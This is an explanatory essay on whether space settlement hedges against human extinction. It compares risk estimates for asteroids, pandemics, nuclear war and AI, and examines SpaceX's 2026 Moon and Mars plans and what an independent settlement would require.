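# Space settlement as a hedge against human extinction: asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and advanced AI compared

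## Why extinction risk is given as a reason to settle space

A space settlement is a community living permanently off Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars or in an orbiting habitat. None exists yet. People have wanted one for science, minerals, national prestige and adventure. Since at least the 1960s, some physicists and astronomers have also argued for one because people living elsewhere could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. The argument has four steps.

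1. Apart from a few astronauts who depend on supplies from the ground, all of humanity lives on one planet.
2. Some events could kill everyone on that planet.
3. A settlement elsewhere that could live without Earth would survive some of those events.
4. So building such a settlement lowers the chance that humanity dies out.

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, makes the same case in terms of separate "pockets" of humanity. He argues that an event can wipe out the species only if it reaches every pocket, and that settling space would create pockets that do not share Earth's catastrophes. Gottlieb accepts that the claim about space is the obvious one to challenge. He counts two pockets as independent if a catastrophe in one does not *necessarily* cause a catastrophe in the other. Earth and Mars could meet this weak condition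 even if 99 of every 100 catastrophes that destroyed one also destroyed the other, in which case the settlement would barely reduce the risk of extinction. How often both would be destroyed depends on the type of catastrophe.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

*Extinction risk* is the chance that every human dies within a stated period. *Existential risk* also includes the chance of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A *global catastrophe* kills or harms people worldwide but may leave survivors who recover. The 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 3 to 6% of the world's population, was a global catastrophe but came nowhere near causing extinction.

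A settlement on Mars would save nobody on Earth. Its value as a hedge lies in the few people it keeps alive and everyone who might descend from them. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. He thought the gap between 99% and 100% was far larger than the gap between no catastrophe and 99%, because humanity's whole future depends on the surviving 1%. Gottlieb reports a survey of lay people in the United States and Britain by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which 83% ranked the three outcomes from best to worst in the expected order. Of those, only about 23.5% judged the step from 99% to 100% to be the bigger one. Gottlieb thinks the majority is wrong, on the ground that almost everything of value lies in the future. Anyone who sides with the majority has much less reason to pay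 for a settlement as insurance, whatever the odds are.

A *refuge* is any place, on Earth or off it, meant to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe. Bunkers and islands can be refuges. An *independent settlement* is one that can renew its people, supplies and machinery without imports from Earth. An outpost that relies on cargo ships would not qualify, because its crew would survive the loss of Earth only until their spare parts ran out. A *shared risk*, which some authors call a correlated risk, is a danger that is likely to destroy the other worlds if it destroys one.

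### The arithmetic of a hedge

Let P be the probability that everyone on Earth dies from some cause within a given period. Let q, the *conditional survival* of a refuge, be the probability that its population carries on, given that everyone else on Earth has died. Without the refuge, humanity dies out with probability P. With it, humanity dies out with probability P × (1 − q). The difference is what the refuge contributes:

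**risk removed = P × q**

Both factors vary with the threat, so the total benefit of a settlement is roughly the sum of these products over all threats. For a shared risk, q is close to zero. For every threat, q is zero until the *readiness date*, when the settlement could first survive the loss of Earth. Suppose a threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth over the coming century, spread evenly over the years. Suppose also that a settlement becomes ready after sixty years and from then on has a 50% chance of outliving Earth. Then 40% of the risk falls after the readiness date, and the settlement averts half of that, so it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 5,000.

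The formula leaves out money, and it takes for granted that building the settlement does not itself change P. Some critics think that spreading through space would raise it. With those gaps in mind, the argument comes down to four questions, which have to be put to every threat separately:

1. How likely is it to kill everyone on Earth?
2. Would a settlement survive it?
3. Would the settlement be ready in time?
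4. Is there a cheaper substitute on Earth?

If a well-stocked bunker would also bring people through a disaster, a settlement adds protection only in cases where the bunker fails and the settlement does not. Seth Baum and colleagues, whom Gottlieb cites, concluded that if lowering the risk of global catastrophe is the only goal, refuges in space are unlikely to be worth their extra cost. Gottlieb answers that shelters on Earth give no protection against a massive asteroid impact, and he sees no threat against which they would clearly do better than a settlement. He also expects the price gap to narrow as launch costs fall. But he admits that his case for settlement is not conclusive. On risks that Earth and a settlement share, he argues only that a settlement can still remove whatever part of the danger is not common to both. This is true, but it leaves open how large that part is.

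### Which catastrophe the advocates had in mind

Those who have argued for settlement on these grounds have pictured very different disasters, and they have not all wanted the same settlement.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Interstellar Transport* (1968), calculated whether exploding hydrogen bombs could push a ship to another star. His cautious design would carry about 20,000 people at 1,000 kilometres a second, should an astronomical disaster force humanity to send out a Noah's ark. It would cost roughly a year's output of the American economy. A faster and smaller design would cost a tenth as much. Dyson estimated that with growth of 4% a year such a ship would become affordable in about two centuries. Colonists who arrived would gain independence from their home government and assure the survival of the species against the worst natural or man-made catastrophes "within the solar system".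 This protection depended on reaching another star, so on his terms a town on Mars would still be in danger. Dyson also wrote that if humanity destroys itself first, the survivors will have no interest in spaceships for quite a long time.

By the 1970s, two more immediate fears were driving the idea. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* traces the decade's pictures of giant orbiting colonies to worry about dwindling resources and nuclear war. Louis Halle, a writer on international relations, argued in "A Hopeful Future for Mankind" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1980) that people living in space would keep humanity going if the powers on Earth fought a nuclear war.

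In *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) estimated how long humanity will last without naming any specific threat. He assumed that there is nothing special about the moment at which we are alive. If today is a random point in humanity's whole span, then with 95% probability it falls in the middle 95% of that span. Between one fortieth and thirty-nine fortieths of the span has then passed, so the future will last between 39 times and one thirty-ninth as long as the past. If the species is 200,000 years old, it has between about 5,100 and 7.8 million years left, and Gott's paper accordingly puts its total lifetime between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

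This is a weak reason for haste. The same reasoning gives a species of age T a t / (T + t) chance of ending within the next t years, which is about 1 in 2,000 for humans over the coming century. The method also uses no evidence except age, so it cannot be used to predict whether the thing that ends life on Earth would reach Mars. Gott still argued that most intelligent species probably never colonise space, and that ours would have to do something remarkable to be an exception. In a later paper, *Space Longevity*, he applied the reasoning to human spaceflight. He argued that it may well not last long because it is young, and that a sensible plan would be to set up a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, while human spaceflight continues.

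Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) emphasised asteroids and comets, which sooner or later threaten any civilisation that stays on one planet. Stephen Hawking told the *Daily Telegraph* in 2001 that in the long run he worried more about biology than about nuclear weapons, because somebody might create a virus that destroyed us, by accident or on purpose. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds rockets with a settlement in mind, was less specific in his 2017 paper on making humanity a multi-planetary species. He said he had no immediate prophecy of doom and mentioned only some eventual extinction event. Gottlieb quotes his best-known phrase for the plan, that we should "back up the hard drive".

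The feared disaster has changed over time, but the proposed remedy has stayed the same. This doesn't refute the argument, since one remedy can protect against several threats. But it makes it easy to combine the likelihood of one threat with the survivability of another, as if both described the same threat. In *The nutshell kings*, a combative defence of settlement against its critics, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2022) writes that people already own weapons capable of destroying their planetary habitat, and that this threat will last as long as humanity has only one habitat. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk on how the dangers had changed, the philosopher Toby Ord says that science knows of no pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to human extinction. If Ord is right, nuclear war, though frightening, contributes rather little to P in the formula.

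### How likely the threats are

Ord's talk was a sequel to his book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his own odds that each of a list of dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. These are the best-known estimates of such risks. Michael Aird (2020), then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, copied them into a public database alongside dozens of estimates by other people. An informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk is one of the few other sources that cover several threats at once.

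The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran a far more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on the various dangers or related subjects. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded forecasters for predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the superforecasters' median estimates with Ord's.

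| Threat | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Conference survey, 2008: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 (0.0001%) | no figure | 0.0043% for all natural causes except disease |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | no figure | part of the same 0.0043% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 0.05% | 0.0018% |
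| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 1% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 (3.3%) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 (10%) | 5% | 0.38% |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 (17%) | 19% | 1% |

The columns do not measure quite the same thing. Ord counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia along with extinction, and his estimates cover twenty more years. The difference may be large for AI. "Unaligned" AI, which others call misaligned AI, pursues goals its makers did not intend. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, but also mentions a gradual slide into a world run by AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. Aird fairly complains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that the book does not make clear which of these scenarios the 1 in 10 covers. Several of these scenarios could leave billions of people alive,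 in which case they do not belong in P.

The tournament's organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. By that definition, humanity would not be extinct if everyone on Earth died while 10,000 people lived in a space settlement. This probably had little effect on the forecasts, since few forecasters can have expected such a settlement by 2100.

All these figures are judgements, but those for natural hazards can be checked against some evidence. Humans have lived through some 2,000 centuries, and if natural causes had carried even a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. People can look back only on a past they survived, which weakens this inference but doesn't invalidate it. Asteroids also leave craters, and astronomers can count those still in orbit, so estimates of the asteroid risk agree well.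 A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which Aird also lists, put that risk at 0.00013% a century, almost exactly Ord's figure. But it put the risk from supervolcanoes at 0.00003%, some three hundred times lower than Ord's.

No such record exists for AI or engineered diseases. Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as showing the right order of magnitude, and added that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird's first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!", and on reflection he thought that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude may still be justified after years of study. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose estimate is also in the database, told an interviewer, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Aird also warns that similar estimates are not independent confirmation, since many of the estimators had read one another's work. Ord's estimates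 also take into account the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks, and would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual.

Ord and the superforecasters both put AI first and natural threats near the bottom, but they agree less about the ratios between the threats than Hadshar says. In her own figures, Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it about five times as dangerous. They also disagree on whether nuclear war or engineered pandemics is the greater threat. As Hadshar acknowledges, they differ on the size of the threats too, and Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than three hundred times the superforecasters' figure.

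The superforecasters also gave odds for a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Comparing these with their odds of extinction shows roughly how likely they thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For nuclear war the figures are 4% and 0.074%, or about one catastrophe in 54. For diseases, natural and engineered together, it is about one in 150. For AI it is between one in five and one in six. These are ratios of medians, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest, contrary to intuition, that the forecasters expected some people on Earth to survive most of the disasters that first come to mind when people talk of leaving it.

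The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results. AI specialists put the chance of extinction through AI at 3%. Months of paid argument barely changed either group's forecasts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the tournament's main report, records "minimal convergence", with the widest gap on AI. It calls for future work to examine, as the most pressing question, why the experts' much higher figures did so little to sway the superforecasters.

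There are reasons to lean each way. Within both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower odds of extinction. This is limited support for the optimists, because superforecasters did better at this mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small set of people who talk to each other a lot. Superforecasters have also been badly wrong about the pace of AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. Being wrong about how fast AI improves doesn't mean they are wrong about extinction, but the two forecasts are connected. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI able to replace human labour in general arrives by 2070.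 On the same assumption, the AI specialists' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. All of them had stopped updating their forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Ord revisited his list in 2024 but gave no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, because of the invasion of Ukraine, the likely end of arms control between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace. For pandemics, he weighed faster vaccines and better ways of detecting new germs against weak public spending and AI tools that could help people build weapons. On AI, he was reassured that language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text and need not act as independent agents, but he was not reassured by the race between the largest companies on Earth to build them.

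Even rough estimates like these help narrow the question when put into the formula. On Ord's odds, a perfect settlement ready tomorrow would remove a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing humanity to an asteroid this century. If his 1 in 10 estimate for AI covered only human extinction, a settlement with just a 1% chance of surviving such an event would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance, a thousand times as much. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the same settlement would still remove a 1 in 26,000 chance. The estimates for engineered pandemics differ even more between forecasters. A settlement with an even chance of surviving one would remove a 1 in 60 risk on Ord's figure and a 1 in 20,000 risk on the superforecasters'.

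## SpaceX's Moon and Mars plans, and what an independent settlement needs

SpaceX has the most advanced real proposal for a settlement, but it falls short of the perfect, immediately available one assumed in those sums. In May 2026 the company filed a prospectus, the document in which a firm describes its business and its risks before it sells shares to the public. The 1 June version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026), contains the survival argument under the heading "Why This Matters Now". The company argues that life on one planet exposes humanity to threats that are "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale", and that moving beyond Earth would bring "species-level redundancy". It adds that it does not want humans to end as the dinosaurs did. Condon's Associated Press article, *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’* (2026),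 compares parts of the document to a Hollywood fantasy. The dinosaurs are an odd example, since on Ord's odds an asteroid is the least likely of the listed threats to end humanity this century.

The company has tied its founder's pay to the plan. On 13 January 2026 the board granted Musk one billion restricted shares in fifteen equal portions. Each portion has its own target for SpaceX's market value, rising from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. All of them also require SpaceX to have established "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants". Musk must still work for the company when the board certifies that it has met both conditions. Fortune (2026) put the potential value of the award at $600 billion or more.

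The condition requires the settlement to be permanent, but not independent. Musk could receive every share even if the million inhabitants still got their medicines and computer chips from Earth. Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX says transport to the Moon and Mars would help bring about a "self-sustaining multiplanetary civilization", but the award does not depend on achieving one. The hedge does depend on self-sufficiency, since even a city of a million has a q close to zero if it relies on supplies from Earth.

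The prospectus gives no date for the Mars city. SpaceX warns investors that the business of carrying people and cargo to Mars does not exist today, that some of its plans need technologies nobody has developed, and that it may be impossible to determine when several goals will be met. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of private doubt. The accounts are more informative. In 2025, SpaceX and the businesses it has since absorbed made capital investments of $12.7 billion in AI and $3.8 billion in space, and spent another $3 billion on research and development for its new rocket.

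### The switch to the Moon

Musk used to dismiss the Moon as a distraction. He had planned to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026). He thought SpaceX could build it in less than ten years, while a Mars city would take twenty or more. Work on the Mars city would start in about five to seven years.

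Musk's reason was that SpaceX could learn faster on the Moon. Earth and Mars line up for a launch only once every 26 months, and the trip takes about six months. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. If a water pump on the Moon had a design fault, engineers could land a better one within weeks. Settlers on Mars might wait more than two and a half years, which would greatly slow a programme that has to find and fix thousands of such faults. The next day Musk added that the Moon would quickly give life a foothold safe from a natural or man-made disaster on Earth.

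Such a settlement would be safe only if it could survive without Earth, and a "self-growing" city might still depend on it. SpaceX plans for the lunar city to make satellites that carry AI computers, building most of their mass from lunar material and shipping the chips and other light parts from Earth. The city could double its floor area every few years and still be unable to replace its own computers. Independence would also be harder on the Moon than on Mars, because the Moon has little of the carbon and nitrogen that crops need, and Musk concedes that fuel is relatively scarce there. On 11 February he spoke of a "self-sustaining" lunar city but gave no date for it. *Musk Embraces the Moon* places any city that can live without supplies from Earth, on the Moon or Mars, in "the realm of science fiction".

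### Starship and the Mars schedule in late 2026

Both cities depend on Starship, a two-stage rocket that SpaceX wants to recover whole and fly again within hours. By February 2026 Starship had made eleven test flights with mixed success, and none had reached orbit. The current version, designed to lift 100 tonnes to Earth orbit, first flew in May on the twelfth flight. In its prospectus SpaceX expected to start delivering cargo to orbit in the second half of the year, and it did. Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September and released a batch of Starlink internet satellites, though SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026).

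A Starship bound for the Moon or Mars uses most of its fuel reaching orbit and has to refill there from other ships. By February, SpaceX had repeatedly postponed this manoeuvre. In mid-October Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, wrote that the rocket "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can fly the full missions. A few days later Wall (2026), in *SpaceX will attempt 1st-ever double Starship rocket catch on next test launch*, reported that the company would try to recover both stages on its next flight. Musk expected the flight in November and thought success more likely than failure. Recovering the upper stage matters a great deal for a settlement because the plan assumes flights cheap enough for a company to afford thousands of them.

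SpaceX's Mars schedule has moved both earlier and later. In June Fortune (2026) reported that the company was aiming for uncrewed cargo flights to Mars as early as 2028, perhaps with Tesla humanoid robots on board. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave it less than a 20% chance of sending people there by 2030. In December the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported that Musk still wanted the first Mars landings to be uncrewed and that he foresaw missions to the Moon in 2028. These dates fit February's "five to seven years" if the 2028 flights are tests and work on a city starts later. But SpaceX has a poor record of meeting its dates. When NASA hired it in 2021 to land astronauts on the Moon with Starship, the target was 2024. It is sensible to treat the current dates as the earliest possible.

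### From a supplied outpost to an independent population

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has asked what it would take to get from the first landing to a settlement that could outlive Earth, assuming Starship works and flies on time. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) divides the process into six stages, each ending with a test.

| Stage | What has to work before the next step |
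|---|---|
| Design and robotic preparation | Machines produce useful output in the real environment, and recover from faults, before anyone counts on local supplies |
| Transit and arrival | Shelter, power, reserves and a way home or a refuge are in place before the crew leaves Earth |
| Establishment | New equipment comes into service faster than old equipment wears out |
| Continued occupation and expansion | Food, air and water recover from breakdowns before reserves run out, and the settlement can cope with a missed delivery |
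| Population regeneration | People are born, grow up, have children and grow old in good health, and the settlement can withstand the loss of part of a generation |
| Increasing independence | Settlers can renew every indispensable product, and the machines that make it, during a long break in imports |

SpaceX's pay condition could be satisfied somewhere around the fourth stage, given enough immigrants. A hedge against the loss of Earth needs all six.

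A settlement without imports can last only as long as the essential good that runs out first. The time each good lasts is the stock on hand, minus the minimum reserve people must keep, divided by the yearly shortfall between use and local production. For example, a settlement that has twelve tonnes of a medicine, must keep two in reserve, and uses one tonne a year more than it makes has enough for ten years. This limit disappears only when local production covers the use of every essential good. Turyshev points out that a surplus of structural material cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst. So a settlement that makes 99% of its supplies by weight may be no safer than one that makes half, if the missing 1% includes something that every air plant needs.

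Breakdowns impose a second limit, because a settlement must detect, isolate and repair each fault before its reserves run out. It has minutes to fix a loss of air pressure, hours or days for a failure in the air supply, and months for a failed crop. It must also refill its reserves before the next breakdown. Turyshev gives the example of a wastewater plant that stops for ten days in every 35. The plant has to treat 35 days' worth of water in the other 25, so its capacity must be at least 35/25, or 1.4 times the normal flow. With less capacity than that, a bigger tank wouldn't solve the problem, because the backlog would grow each cycle and eventually fill any tank.

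### Machinery, power and cover

Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 residents growing by 1% a year needs about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident per year, to replace what wears out and to equip newcomers. That is 1,800 tonnes a year, or 3,900 tonnes for each 26-month launch window. The current version of Starship should lift 100 tonnes to Earth orbit. If every ship could land that much on Mars, 39 would have to land safely at each window, before counting passengers. At the same rate per resident, SpaceX's planned city of a million would need 39,000 ships per window. This estimate is crude, because a large city shares its machinery and makes more of its own goods. Even so, it shows why nobody can supply a city of that size from Earth indefinitely, and why advocates of a large settlement must also support local industry.

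Turyshev finds that when the 1,000 residents make this equipment themselves, the settlement's average electricity use rises from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. The higher figure could be anywhere from 17 to 26, depending on how long the equipment lasts. Even the lower figure, 11.8 kilowatts per person, is about eight times US electricity use per person for all purposes. The settlers would also have to be able to make parts and replacements for the extra power plants. In a separate example, a small factory with an output of 100 tonnes a year cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, after three years of getting it up to speed. But the factory still needs some imported inputs, which the settlement would lose if Earth were gone.

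Wear and tear also limits how large a settlement can grow on a given flow of supplies. In Turyshev's reference case, equipment arrives at 3,000 tonnes a year, and the settlement would reach its planned size of 27,000 tonnes of equipment in nine years if nothing wore out. With realistic wear it takes about thirteen years, and at 1,000 tonnes a year it never gets there. If 6% of installed equipment fails for good each year, which is roughly the rate that fits these results, 1,000 tonnes a year is only enough to replace the losses from a stock of about 17,000 tonnes, so growth stops there. The number of people a fleet of rockets can carry is therefore a poor guide to how large a city it can sustain.

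A Mars settlement would need heavy shielding from radiation, because the planet has a thin atmosphere and no global magnetic field, so cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach the ground. Turyshev calculates that limiting the dose from these rays to 10 millisieverts a year, about four times the average natural dose on Earth, would take around 63,000 tonnes of cover for each hectare of living space. That is 6.3 tonnes per square metre, or roughly four metres of loose soil. Bringing it from Earth would take 630 Starship landings per hectare, so the cover has to be local soil, which robots could heap up before anyone arrives. This is perhaps the least worrying requirement, because it takes only digging, but most people would spend most of their lives underground or close to it.

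### Pregnancy and childhood

Even with all this engineering, an independent settlement would eventually die out if its settlers could not have healthy children. By November 2025 people had lived on the International Space Station continuously for 25 years, but they were adults chosen for their health, and they came home after months. Nobody has been pregnant in space. Gravity is 38% of Earth's on Mars and about 17% on the Moon. Nobody has lived in Martian gravity, and the longest Apollo stay on the Moon lasted three days.

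The limited evidence comes from animals and is not encouraging. In the mouse experiments Turyshev cites, the lowest gravity that preserved the chosen measures of muscle strength and muscle type was 67% of Earth's, and Mars has only about 38%. Turyshev says this does not establish a threshold for humans, and muscle measurements do not show how an embryo would develop. He lists as unresolved the effects of lifelong low gravity and mixed radiation, pregnancy and child development on Mars, and the fertility of people who grow up there.

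A rotating habitat could supply the missing gravity. If its radius is 224 metres, spinning twice a minute gives its occupants their full Earth weight. A slower spin is easier on the inner ear but requires a larger radius. Settlers might conceive, give birth and raise small children there and work elsewhere. This may be the best solution if low gravity turns out to be harmful, but the population's survival would then depend on a very large rotating machine, which the settlers would have to be able to rebuild.

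More money can only slightly shorten the time needed to find out whether a settlement could survive without Earth. Turyshev thinks that, with sustained investment, experiments under controlled gravity, repairable habitats and pilot plants for local resources are credible aims for the next ten to twenty years. A broad local industry would take further decades. The last question to be answered will be whether people born away from Earth can have healthy children, because some of them must first grow up and try. If the first child is born on Mars in 2045, the answer will come around 2070. A settlement might be capable of outliving Earth before anyone has shown that it is, but until then its funders won't know whether it can. Turyshev calls habitation supported from Earth a credible path, but he concludes of a population that could continue independently that "its completion cannot yet be dated".

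### How many people

Published estimates of the smallest workable settlement run from 22 people to a million. They differ so much mainly because they answer different questions.

The figure of 22 comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), by a team at George Mason University in Virginia that included the computational social scientist Anamaria Berea. In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows individual rules, and researchers observe how the group behaves. The settlers in this model had different skills and one of four personality types, which affected how well they coped with stress and accidents. They ran a mining outpost for 28 simulated years, and the researchers looked for the smallest starting group that would sustain at least ten people. Ships from Earth brought supplies throughout. The result is therefore relevant to staffing a remote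 base, such as a station in Antarctica, but it is no guide to surviving the loss of Earth, which the researchers were not studying.

Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer at the Bordeaux Institute of Technology, estimated how many people a settlement would need to survive on local resources. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), he compared the hours settlers can work each year with the hours needed to grow food, produce energy, make tools, build and look after one another. Many of these tasks take less time per person as the group grows. If an oxygen plant takes 2,000 hours a year to run, each member of a group of ten has to work 200 of those hours, while each member of a group of a hundred has to work only 20. The minimum is the size at which the hours available first cover the hours needed, and Salotti put it at 110 people.

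His method is sound within its limits and identifies the right trade-off. But the result depends on estimates of working hours, and nobody has ever made glass, pumps or antibiotics on Mars. A refuge must also survive years that are worse than average. A group of 110 that can only just do all its work has no spare labor if an accident kills its two best chemists or an infection puts thirty people in bed. The calculation also leaves out the slower danger of inbreeding, and 110 people of mixed ages include perhaps 25 couples who could have children.

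Musk used the figure of a million people before the pay award, in the 2017 paper on making humanity multi-planetary. He gave it as the threshold for a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars, which he thought would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. SpaceX does not explain the number in the prospectus. It is at least a guess about the right thing, the number of specialists a modern economy needs, but a million may be too few. The firms that make advanced chips, and the chain of suppliers behind them, are spread over many countries of tens or hundreds of millions of people. A settlement could manage with far fewer than a million if it made do with simpler products or if robots did most of the work. Even two million settlers could fail if they all worked in trades that relied on imports. Turyshev's tests seem a better guide than any head count, because they cover which goods the settlers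 can renew and whether their children are healthy.

### *A City on Mars* and the case for starting anyway

The best-known sceptics are Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, who set out to write a hopeful guide to settling space and changed their minds during the research. In *A City on Mars* (2023), they argue that enthusiasts have concentrated on rockets and neglected nearly everything else. Scientists know almost nothing about having children in space. In the best-known attempt to seal people in with their own food and air, eight people spent two years from 1991 inside Biosphere 2 in Arizona. They went hungry, and when the oxygen level fell, managers had to add more. The law is also unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on other worlds, so a rush for the few good sites on the Moon could set nuclear powers against each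 other.

The Weinersmiths argue that even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, Earth would be a far better place to live than Mars, which has no breathable air and has toxic salts in its soil. An economy independent of Earth would need an enormous population, so they consider a backup a very distant prospect at best. They would rather spend decades researching reproduction, closed ecosystems and law, and then send a large number of settlers together, than hurry small groups to Mars.

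The comparison with a ruined Earth is a strong argument against expecting to escape to Mars in comfort. It doesn't answer the case for a settlement as a hedge against extinction, because Earth's breathable air wouldn't help if everyone there had died. The comparison does fit the superforecasters' view that most catastrophes would leave survivors, since a planet with air, water and soil has many places where people could survive.

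Advocates have a better reply to the advice to wait, which is that much of the missing knowledge can come only from going. A laboratory on Earth cannot produce lunar gravity for longer than a few seconds, and learning how fast Martian dust ruins a seal requires testing on Mars. Musk was making this point when he spoke of launching to the Moon every ten days, and SpaceX describes the Moon in its prospectus as a testing ground for closed ecosystems and long-duration habitats. On this view, small outposts would provide the research that the Weinersmiths want.

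The reply is right about outposts, but it is a weak argument for building cities. A few dozen adult volunteers and some colonies of mice, on the Moon or in a rotating station, could settle many of the open questions. The need for such experiments is no reason to send families or promise a million inhabitants before the results are known. Turyshev's findings support the Weinersmiths on reproduction. They also support the advocates on method, since he thinks outposts supplied from Earth are feasible and wants experiments at each stage. The remaining dispute is over how much to spend and how harmful a delay would be.

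### The cost of being late

The formula in the previous section, risk removed = P × q, suits a refuge that already exists. For one still under construction, both factors depend on the date. Let p(t) be the chance that everyone on Earth dies in year t, and q(t) the chance that the settlement would carry on if that happened. Then

**risk removed = the sum, over all years, of p(t) × q(t)**

Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth over the next hundred years, spread evenly, and a settlement is ready after thirty years, with a q of 0.9 from then on. The first thirty years carry 0.30 percentage points of the risk, and the settlement can't reduce that part because it would die along with Earth. It removes 90% of the other 0.70 points, or 0.63 points. Multiplying the full 1% by 0.9 would overstate the reduction as 0.90 points.

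| Settlement ready after | Percentage points of risk removed, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.90 |
| 10 years | 0.81 |
| 30 years | 0.63 |
| 60 years | 0.36 |
| 100 years | 0 |

Each year of delay here lowers the chance of saving humanity by 0.009 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000. Anyone who values the human future as highly as Parfit did will find that a serious argument for haste. The argument is weaker over a longer period, because if the same yearly risk continued for 500 years, waiting thirty years would forfeit only 6% of the benefit.

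Musk's "less than ten years" for the Moon and "20+" for Mars are estimates for building a city, not for when it would be ready to survive independently. His 2017 estimate of 40 to 100 years does refer to self-sufficiency. If the first ships leave five years from now, Mars would be ready in 45 to 105 years, and the formula gives a reduction in extinction risk of between half a point and nothing. Turyshev refuses to name a date, but the formula can include that uncertainty as a probability. For someone who gives even odds to readiness after thirty years, and otherwise expects none this century, the 0.63 falls by half to about 0.32.

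A settlement would also probably become safe gradually. If q climbs steadily from zero in year 30 to 0.9 in year 60, as the settlers learn to make one essential product after another, the total comes to about 0.50 points. In this example, raising q from 0.9 to 1 is worth as much as being ready almost eight years sooner. If a lunar city were ready after twenty years and a Martian city with a q of 0.9 after thirty, the lunar city would be the better hedge only if its own q were above 0.79. That may be hard to reach, because the city would have to import chips and the Moon is short of carbon and nitrogen.

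These calculations all spread the risk evenly over the century. That is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes, which strike at about the same average rate in every century, but it may be badly wrong for a danger that depends on new technology. If half of the 1% risk fell within the first thirty years, the settlement that is ready in year 30 would remove 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.63, and if all of it fell in those years, the settlement would remove none.

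## Asteroids and comets

Asteroids and comets are the best understood of the threats used to argue for space settlement, and the constant yearly risk in those examples describes them well.

### How a large impact kills

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly 10 kilometres across struck the coast of what is now Mexico, near Chicxulub, and left a crater some 180 kilometres wide. The energy of an impact is half the mass times the square of the speed, and mass grows with the cube of the diameter. A body that size, with twice the density of water and a speed of 30 kilometres a second, would release 4.7 × 10²³ joules, or roughly the energy of 100 million one-megaton hydrogen bombs.

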